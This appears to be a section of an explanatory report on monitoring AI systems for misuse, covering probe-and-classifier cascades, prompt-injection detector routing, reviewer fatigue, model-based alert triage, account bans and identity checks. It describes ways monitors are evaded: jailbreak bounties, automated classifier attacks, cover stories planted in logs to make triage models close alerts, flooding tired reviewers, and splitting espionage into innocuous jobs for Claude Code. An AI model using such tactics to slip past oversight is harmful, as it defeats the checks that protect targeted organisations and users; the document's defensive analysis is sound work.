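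Such a probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the text as it arrives. Two conversations might open with the same paragraph about fertiliser, and only one might go on to ask about explosives. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the harmless opening a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token by the probe's smoothed score for it, so tokens the probe already rates as harmless hardly affect training. The score can then stay low through the opening and rise when the harmful part begins. The method also heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless conversations, which suits a monitor whose flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

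On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5. The best version read every layer and let about 1.4% of attacks through. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which matters much less in a first stage than in a monitor that makes the final decision.

Anthropic's production system puts a probe first and the Haiku-based classifier second. The classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe, however. For an escalated exchange, the system calculates

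final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any answer with a final score above 0. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85 and the system blocks the answer. If the probe gives only 2, the final score is −0.25 and the answer goes through. Combining the scores can therefore stop an attack that the classifier alone would miss, which recovers some of the recall that a cascade usually loses. It helps that the probe and the classifier agreed with each other less than two separate classifiers did, for reasons a later section explains. An attack that the probe scores below the escalation threshold still gets through.

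### How the four versions compare

Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

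The cost formula fits these results well. A probe uses almost no compute, so the total is about 0.055 of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything, compared with 0.433 for the two-stage version. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, and the reported reduction is roughly eightfold. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% in compute if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

| System | Cost relative to last generation | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries |
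|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate prompt and answer classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 |

The reduction in compute is by far the clearest result. Whether and how much refusals improved depends on the comparison. Anthropic's announcement compares the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but Anthropic's later implementation of the original design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the production system does.

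The evidence on robustness comes from a bounty programme that paid up to $35,000. Participants had to find a single method of getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

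The production system's count of one vulnerability could be due to luck. If the system were only as robust as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The campaigns also differed, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. The figures support the claim that the production system is about as robust as its predecessors with a fraction of the compute, but they only weakly support calling it the most robust of the four.

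Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in comparable detail. However, a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the result depends on who is attacking. The same caution applies to the production system, for which the programme also found no universal jailbreak.

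### Escalating the uncertain cases

Anthropic's probe escalates whatever looks suspicious. For GPT-5, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has first checked only whether the content concerns biology. Google's design escalates the cases in which the probe is unsure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, which is built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and examines only the user's input. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

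This avoids a second check on obvious attacks, but it leaves the first monitor less room for mistakes. Nobody reviews a score above the upper threshold, so a false positive there affects the user directly.

One combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Deferring to the language model about 8% of the time also gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Error here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. A probe can therefore have a low error and still miss many attacks. The one that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments had an error of 2.6%, close to Flash's 2.0%, but it missed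 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%.

Long prompts were particularly hard to monitor. A user might paste in several code repositories, totaling hundreds of thousands of tokens, with one harmful request among them. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of such attacks because the harmless text outweighed the request. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt fixes this, but a longer prompt then has more chances to trigger a false alarm, and one such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

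Google has used these findings to deploy probes in its Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

### When the probe is the better monitor

Google's and Anthropic's designs assume that the second monitor is more accurate, but results from newer probes cast doubt on this. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that carries a small memory forward from token to token, for use on a model called Beam. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions with agents. They then compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the same text, after setting both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate calibration set. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, and Kimi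 K3 caught 72.7%.

If Kimi K3 had to confirm the probe's flags at that setting, the cascade's recall could not exceed 72.7%. A second check might still be useful, however. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 0.03%, though Kimi K3 classified whole sessions and the probe scored every token. The language models also did better than the probe on single requests when few false positives were allowed. A developer could lower the second monitor's threshold for escalated cases, or combine the two scores as Anthropic does.

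In another test, the team replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this result measures how well the probe catches existing attacks. An attacker who could adapt to the probe might do better.

Alfano and colleagues also measured a probe's overhead in a working system, which includes more than the probe's arithmetic. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, output slowed by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the slowdown to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in addition to the four that ran the model. Probes are spreading despite this overhead. OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its GPT-5.6 models, where they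 can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

A model can also do the first check itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking it to assess the conversation's safety. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words, including a priority score for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those it rated high priority. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count attacks that both missed. The assessment also comes too late to block the answer.

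### Choosing a monitor for each input

A fixed cascade always starts with the same monitor, so it repeats that monitor's mistakes whenever the monitor gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the monitors separately for each input. Its system, SCOUT, looks for prompt injections with a pool of fast detectors, from keyword rules that run in under a millisecond to small trained classifiers. It can also call GPT-4o, which takes about a second and a half.

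The reason to choose between detectors is that they catch different attacks. In one category of the researchers' benchmark, a small classifier called DeBERTa missed no attacks, while GPT-4o missed 21%. In another, DeBERTa missed 36% and GPT-4o missed 14%.

SCOUT first compares the new input with 400 stored examples on which every detector has already run, and retrieves the ten most similar, matching them by how the injection works, not by topic. A small language model uses the detectors' results on those ten to reason briefly about the new input and predict which detectors will judge it correctly. The cheap detectors it predicts will be right then vote, and those with better records get more weight. If one side gets a large enough share of the vote (at least 87.5% in the main test), that verdict is final. Otherwise the case goes to GPT-4o, unless the small model predicts that GPT-4o will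 be wrong, in which case the result of the vote stands. If the small model predicts that none of the cheap detectors will be right, GPT-4o decides alone.

On a benchmark of 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs, SCOUT missed 6.3% of attacks, while GPT-4o checking every input missed 11.8%. SCOUT also took 40% less time, but it blocked 7.2% of harmless inputs, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o. A cascade with the same detectors but no prediction step missed 9.0% of attacks and took longer than SCOUT. The prediction step therefore helped, though on a benchmark of this size the difference is only about seven attacks.

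The researchers also ran SCOUT without retraining on three other benchmarks, each with two language models as the final judge. It missed fewer attacks than the judge alone in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, which tested conflicts between instructions of different rank, SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks and GPT-4o alone missed 0.8%. Most of the cheap detectors did little better than chance on that benchmark, and choosing among them cannot make up for a skill they all lack.

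The selection step also gives an attacker a new target. An attacker who knew the 400 stored examples could try to write an injection that resembles the ones a weak detector handles well, so that SCOUT wrongly relies on that detector. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks on the selection step.

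## How many alarms can human reviewers handle?

Some cascades end with a person, who can check far fewer cases than software can. When the base rate, the share of all cases that are real attacks, is low, even an accurate monitor sends that person mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000) described this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* for software that watches computer systems for break-ins.

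Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges a day and 10 of them are attacks. Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which is about the share of traffic that Anthropic's production cascade would have refused. On average the monitor flags 9.5 of the attacks. It also flags 0.05% of the other 999,990 exchanges, or 500 of them. The reviewers receive about 510 alarms, and under 2% are real. In general,

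share of alarms that are real = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Changing b or f by a factor of ten has a large effect:

| Attacks per million exchanges | False positive rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 510 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 595 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 501 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 60 | 16% |
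| 10 | 0.5% | 5,009 | 0.2% |

Raising recall to 100% would hardly change the first row, because only 10 of the 510 alarms would be real, which is still under 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms.

Axelsson's example is a small computer network with two intrusions a day and a single security officer, who probably has other duties. The network produces a million log records a day, which Axelsson groups into 100,000 events. If the detector raises 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Axelsson wanted no more than one false alarm per 100,000 events, or one a day. At that rate, about 58% of alarms would be real if the detector caught 70% of intrusions. Axelsson assumed that people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half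 the time, based on research in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had yet tested this on security staff.

### What reviewers face

Real security teams work with worse ratios than Axelsson's. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a US supercomputing centre. The centre's nine security staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020. About 0.01% of the alerts were linked to successful attacks.

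Many of the rest were not ordinary mistakes. At least 27% came from attacks that had failed, and 49% were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern that had a legitimate explanation. Similarly, a chatbot's monitor can flag a toxicology lecturer who asks how nerve agents work. The reviewer then has to find out who is asking and why, which the flagged text may not show.

Four of the 11 successful attacks in those four years triggered no network alert, so more people reading the alerts would not have found them.

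*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured how false alarms affect the people who check them. In the experiment, 52 volunteers recruited through a university judged whether logins from two distant cities meant that someone had stolen an account. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The median participant in each group caught around 85% of the real attacks. But the median share of escalations that were correct was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second, and the second group took longer per alarm, averaging 21.4 seconds compared with 15.6. One participant in the second group reported escalating extra cases so that no threat would go unnoticed.

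Over a session of about an hour, more false alarms made people slower and more cautious but did not significantly reduce how many attacks they caught. This result may not hold when attacks are rarer. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people missed more attacks when 99% of cases were harmless, a rate closer to the 98% in the chatbot example.

At 21.4 seconds each, 510 alarms take one person about three hours. But those volunteers had a short table of facts and a guide to interpreting it. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a long conversation, the same alarms take 85 hours, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. A service with a hundred times the traffic would need over a thousand reviewers.

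### When more review makes a system less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse as the alarms accumulate. An AI agent proposes actions such as deleting files or deploying code, and a program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A person reviews every action that scores at or above a threshold (a later section covers such approval prompts). The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews, n, passes a capacity, C. After that,

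reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the chance of stopping one falls to 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this formula to 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated 64% of all actions. Even then, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, because the guard was weak on such hard cases. Escalating everything let 57% through, because the tired reviewer approved actions that a fresh one would have stopped. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate rose to 72% and only 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when everything was escalated.

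These fatigue results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the finding follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to data from real people. The formula also leaves out rest breaks and shift changes, which a manager could use to restore capacity. Still, the simulation gives a good reason to measure reviewers' accuracy late in a shift before sending them more alarms.

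An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. Turan considers an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones, and compares a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions with one that escalates 26%. The reviewer has a capacity of 25 in both cases. After 50 harmless actions, the first policy has sent the reviewer 44 of them, and the malicious action gets through about 40% of the time. The second policy has sent 13, so the reviewer is still fresh and stops the malicious action.

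Under the 26% policy, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire. By about 250, the attack succeeds 80% of the time, which is the model's maximum. The policy therefore makes flooding take more actions but doesn't prevent it. It also has a higher risk threshold, so a well-disguised action might never reach the reviewer.

### Letting a model sort the alerts

A language model can read the alerts first and close those it judges harmless. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The attacks included stolen login sessions and staff abusing their access. In one run, a day's 422,509 logged events produced 4,732 suspicious signals. Software linked signals about the same person, device or program, combining them into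 85 alerts, each with a risk score.

When the model could close any of these alerts, false positives fell from 32.7 a day to about three. But the model also closed alerts for between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the software had detected, removing them from the analysts' queue. Attackers could get it to close more by planting cover stories in the logs, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. An adaptive attacker with eight attempts got the weaker of two models to close 56% of the attack cases it had not already closed on its own.

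Canale then restricted what the model could close. Rare, severe signals went straight to analysts, and so did every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model could close other alerts only if it judged them benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated two-day periods, this version, using Google's Gemini 4, cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The software had detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 were left to the model, which missed none. In three new simulations, it missed four of the 23 attacks left to it.

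The limit on risk scores prevented the loss of more attacks than the limit on confidence did. One small model that Canale trained for the job gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped it, and it lost 15 of the 25 attacks. Far more attacks, 82 of the 209, never reached any model because the software missed them. The software detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

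It is hard to tell from the drop in false positives how much work the model would save analysts. Analysts opened about 91 case files a day, and the model reduced those containing no attack from 11.1 to 4.7, so most of the reading remained, partly because the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one. At a realistic attack rate, false alarms would make up much more of the work, and Canale expects them to fill the analysts' day unless the software merges related alerts.

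A model's errors also depend on how it investigates. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave a model 1,247 alerts and tools for searching the surrounding logs. They tried five common ways of organising its reasoning, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Four of the five closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which the searches found nothing, although the model may only have looked in the wrong place.

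In their redesign, one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. But the attacks in this test were easy to identify, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms.

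The best evidence on how people work with such a model comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts using Microsoft's own AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from letting the agent close emails it judged harmless without anyone reading them.

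Bono also planted wrong verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono takes this as a reason not to have people review the agent's "harmless" verdicts. Another response would be to hide the verdict until the analyst has decided.

Security staff worry about this kind of reliance too. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 of them at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). As they hand more work to language models, they are starting to worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks, and most reject using the models for core decisions such as analysing an incident.

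### Choosing what people read

Raising the monitor's threshold is the simplest way to shorten the queue. Suppose a higher threshold in the chatbot example reduces the false positive rate to 0.005% and recall to 70%. Reviewers then get 57 alarms a day instead of 510, but the monitor misses three attacks a day instead of one every two days. Better detection rules can reduce this trade-off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that analysts have significantly more work when rules are broadly worded or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Applying better design principles at one security centre reduced the work while maintaining coverage.

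A team can also keep the low threshold and read a random sample of the alarms. Reading one in ten would mean reading 51 alarms a day, of which one, on average, would be a real attack. Sampling works badly against an attacker who needs only one success, but better against one who keeps trying. If someone triggers 20 alarms, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Sampling also gives an unbiased estimate of how many alarms are real. Sampling unflagged exchanges to find attacks the monitor missed is much less useful. If the monitor misses one attack every two days among a million exchanges a day, a reviewer who reads a thousand unflagged exchanges a day would find a missed attack about once every 2,000 days.

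Ranking cases by severity lets reviewers spend the same reading time on the ones that look worst. In Canale's simulation, a team that read only the ten highest-scored case files each day found 46% of attacks with the best scoring method and 25% with ordinary tuned rules. But nobody reads the lowest-ranked cases, so an attacker who makes each step look minor may escape review. Ranking also gets harder as a service grows. When Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one system found with a limit of ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32%.

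Automatic action needs no reviewer and is faster. Canale compared software that acted on the model's verdicts with people who reviewed every alert. The people contained 32 attacks to the software's 17, but they typically took 28.7 minutes rather than 8.9 and had 76 reviews to do each day rather than six. Two of the software's 16 daily actions affected harmless activity. Canale recommends automatic action only where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

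Wrongly banning a user is a more serious mistake. If the chatbot in the example banned everyone its monitor flagged, it could ban about 500 innocent people a day to remove nine or ten attackers. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%.

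These figures don't give a false positive rate, because the bans cover more than misuse, including use from unsupported regions. A wrongly banned user may also give up or move to a competitor instead of appealing. Appeals put work back on the reviewers, and 398,000 in six months is about 2,200 a day.

Careful human review prevents some wrongful bans but reduces privacy. Anthropic's classifiers already check user interactions for policy violations in real time, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). With human review, a false alarm can lead a stranger to read a private conversation. In the chatbot example, this would happen about 500 times a day if people read every alarm.

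An alarm can have consequences outside the service. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and that mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that a small team reviewed such conversations and could refer them to the police. If a model closed more of the alarms, people would read fewer conversations, but they would also have fewer chances to notice the model's mistakes.

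## What happens after an alarm?

Once a monitor or reviewer has classified an alarm as probably real, the developer can do anything from stopping one answer to withdrawing an ability from every user. Software can handle the mildest responses alone, because a mistake only delays someone by a few seconds or deprives them of one answer. A ban or a report to the police needs much better evidence, because a wrongly accused user can lose their work or have officers come to their home.

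### From a blocked answer to a ban

A system can block an answer based on one suspicious exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company does this for Astra, a model it released in September 2026. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. In higher-risk uses, classifiers check the model's activations while it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a second check. If the second check confirms the harm, the system ends the answer. Otherwise the text resumes, so a false alarm delays the answer only briefly.

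A user who is wrongly blocked can rephrase the question. An attacker can do the same, so developers also act on the account that sent the request.

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter set of limits, which the company switches on for accounts it considers higher-risk. Many cybersecurity tasks are dual-use, meaning defenders and attackers both need them. Under the stricter limits, Astra refuses most of the dual-use tasks it would normally help with, and the monitors process more context. This response suits an account that has made several doubtful requests, none of them bad enough for a ban.

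The response to an alarm can also restrict legitimate users. Someone who breaks into a client's network with the client's permission makes much the same requests as a criminal. For these users OpenAI has a trusted access programme, in which individuals verify their identity and organisations apply on behalf of their staff. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under those of the trusted programme.

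Users can't contest a restriction they don't know about. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said its AI would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). But attackers also learn from such notices when they have set off an alarm.

When deciding on suspensions and bans, OpenAI looks at an account's behaviour over time, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together or get usable laboratory instructions. An account that passes a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, tighten its limits, cut off its access to advanced biology or cyber abilities, or suspend or ban it.

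Anthropic's measures include warnings, suspensions and terminations. A suspension makes sense when the evidence is strong enough to stop the activity but investigators still have questions, because they can restore the account by lifting it. To reverse a ban, the user has to appeal. At Anthropic, the user fills in a form and staff investigate why the company disabled the account, according to *Identity verification on Claude*.

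Banning a business can cut off many innocent people, because a company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send the requests of thousands of customers through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the app's other customers.

Human review can come before any of these measures. An appeal cannot restore the privacy lost in that review, because even a reviewer who clears the account has read the conversation.

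### Reporting a user or restricting everyone

The hardest decision about a single user is whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to report the case. OpenAI banned the account but did not go to the police. It later told the Canadian government that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

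The shooter also had a second account. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it only after the police had named the suspect. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the company then promised to get better at detecting people who evade bans, and changed its threshold so that a similar case would lead to a referral.

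Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. But the case shows that banning a person stops the company from seeing what they write, unless it recognises their next account. A lower threshold for referrals will catch more people who are planning violence, but it will also send the police to more people who were venting or writing fiction, and the company can't undo those visits by admitting a mistake. The base-rate problem is severe here because planned killings are far rarer than violent talk.

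A developer can restrict the whole service without evidence against any particular user, but it needs evidence that an ability is dangerous and that its monitors can't identify who should have it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because the same research can lead to painkillers or poisons. The company concluded that advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only through programmes for trusted users. It had already released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. A developer can lift such a restriction at any time, but until then legitimate researchers have to qualify for access or do without.

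### Why alarms have to be joined up

Suppose each of an attacker's tries has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding unnoticed. If the system treats each request separately and never acts against the account, failed tries have almost no consequences for the attacker, who has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand tries and a 99% chance in five thousand.

A ban changes this, provided that the system adds up the flags from the same account. Let s be the probability that a try succeeds unnoticed and d the probability that it triggers a flag. The remaining tries fail without triggering one. If the developer bans an account after k flags, then

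chance of success before the ban = 1 − (d / (s + d))^k

Tries that fail without being flagged change nothing, so they can be left out of the calculation. If each try has a chance s of succeeding and a chance d of being flagged, a share d / (s + d) of the remaining tries are flagged. The attacker loses the account without succeeding if the first k remaining tries are all flagged. With s = 0.001, d = 0.5 and k = 5, the share is 0.5 / 0.501, or 99.8%. The chance of five flags in a row is 0.998⁵, or 99%, so the attacker has a 1% chance of success.

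The ban works by limiting the number of tries. At one flag for every two tries, an account lasts about ten tries. An attacker with 100 accounts therefore gets about a thousand tries, and the chance of success goes back up to 63%.

| Chance of unnoticed success (s) | Chance of a flag (d) | Flags before a ban (k) | Success with 1 account | Success with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0% | 63% |
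| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 5 | 9.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Banning on the first flag would ban many harmless users, despite its attractive results in the table. If the monitor has a false positive rate of 0.05%, a user with a thousand harmless exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a one in 6,000 chance of at least five. This assumes that false alarms occur at random. A toxicology lecturer who asks about nerve agents every week would reach five flags quickly, which is a good reason to have a person review the account before banning it.

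The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. An attacker who finds a jailbreak on the sixtieth account can use it on the sixty-first and give it to other people, so the chance of success on later tries may be much higher than s.

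Some attackers need more than one success. OpenAI is less concerned about a single dangerous answer on biology because it thinks someone trying to make a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps. If an attacker needed two answers and the chance of getting each was independent, the chance of getting both from one account in the first row of the table would be about 0.006%. A reusable jailbreak removes most of this advantage for the defender.

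### Looking across many accounts

In the example with 100 accounts, the attacker does well because the developer counts each account's flags separately. If the developer could see that one person controlled all 100, and banned them together after five flags in total, the chance of success would fall back to 1%. Batch-level monitoring is meant to do this by looking for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts.

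In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reports that an automated attack costing a few hundred dollars beat two leading classifiers. The attack needed over 600,000 queries and raised many flags, but AISI's test accounts for one of the two systems were exempt from bans. If half of 600,000 queries triggered a flag and the developer banned each account after five flags, the attacker would go through 60,000 accounts. AISI recommends monitoring interactions in batches because it doubts that better classifiers would be enough if they looked at only one interaction at a time.

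Volume is one such pattern. Anthropic says that in 2026, people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models without permission. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A busy programmer's software might also produce the average of about 860 exchanges a day per account, but the total is much harder to explain innocently.

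Anthropic looks for accounts connected to proxy services, which pass on other people's requests and hide where they came from. It then tries to attribute the activity to one organisation, so that it can act against all the accounts together. This can fail if Anthropic doesn't know about some of them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

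Sometimes the developer can't connect related requests because it lacks the information to do so. Some business customers use services with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. Some software sends requests to OpenAI without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's monitors still check these requests and can send an alert, but the system can't assemble them into one history or automatically pause the conversation. Keeping more data would make patterns easier to see, but it would reduce the privacy of everyone whose data is kept.

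Several people can also share one account. Anthropic found a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. One of them used it to write a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The total number of flags on such an account is weak evidence about any one customer.

### Making accounts harder to replace

With the numbers in the first row of the table, an attacker needs about 100 accounts on average for one success. If an account costs a dollar, one success costs about $100. If each new account also requires a fresh identity that costs $50, one success costs about $5,000. Many attackers would give up at that price, even though the monitor is no better than before. Raising the attacker's cost is the main security reason for checking identities.

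Anthropic can require an identity check when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Individuals need an original government document with a photo, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. The company doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital identity cards. Businesses also have to provide their legal name, address and registration number.

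Anthropic acknowledges that honest people can fail the identity check because of a blurry photo or an expired document, so it allows several attempts and then lets them contact staff. A separate company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. The check still burdens people who don't have suitable documents or don't want to hand them over to use a chatbot, and the attacker may avoid that burden.

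Criminals already get around identity checks. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated sent victims to a copy of another service's verification page. The victims completed a real check there, and the group took over their verified sessions. Stolen access keys avoid the check because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. A French-speaking hacker targeting European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' use. Banning the owner would punish a victim, so the sensible response is to cancel the key and tell the owner it was stolen.

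When accounts are this easy to replace, the number of bans is a poor measure of security. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million a year later. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but a single organisation can use up thousands of accounts.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a rare account of a response from detection to bans. The company believes a Chinese state-sponsored group used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins.

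The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and the attackers mostly chose targets and approved the main steps.

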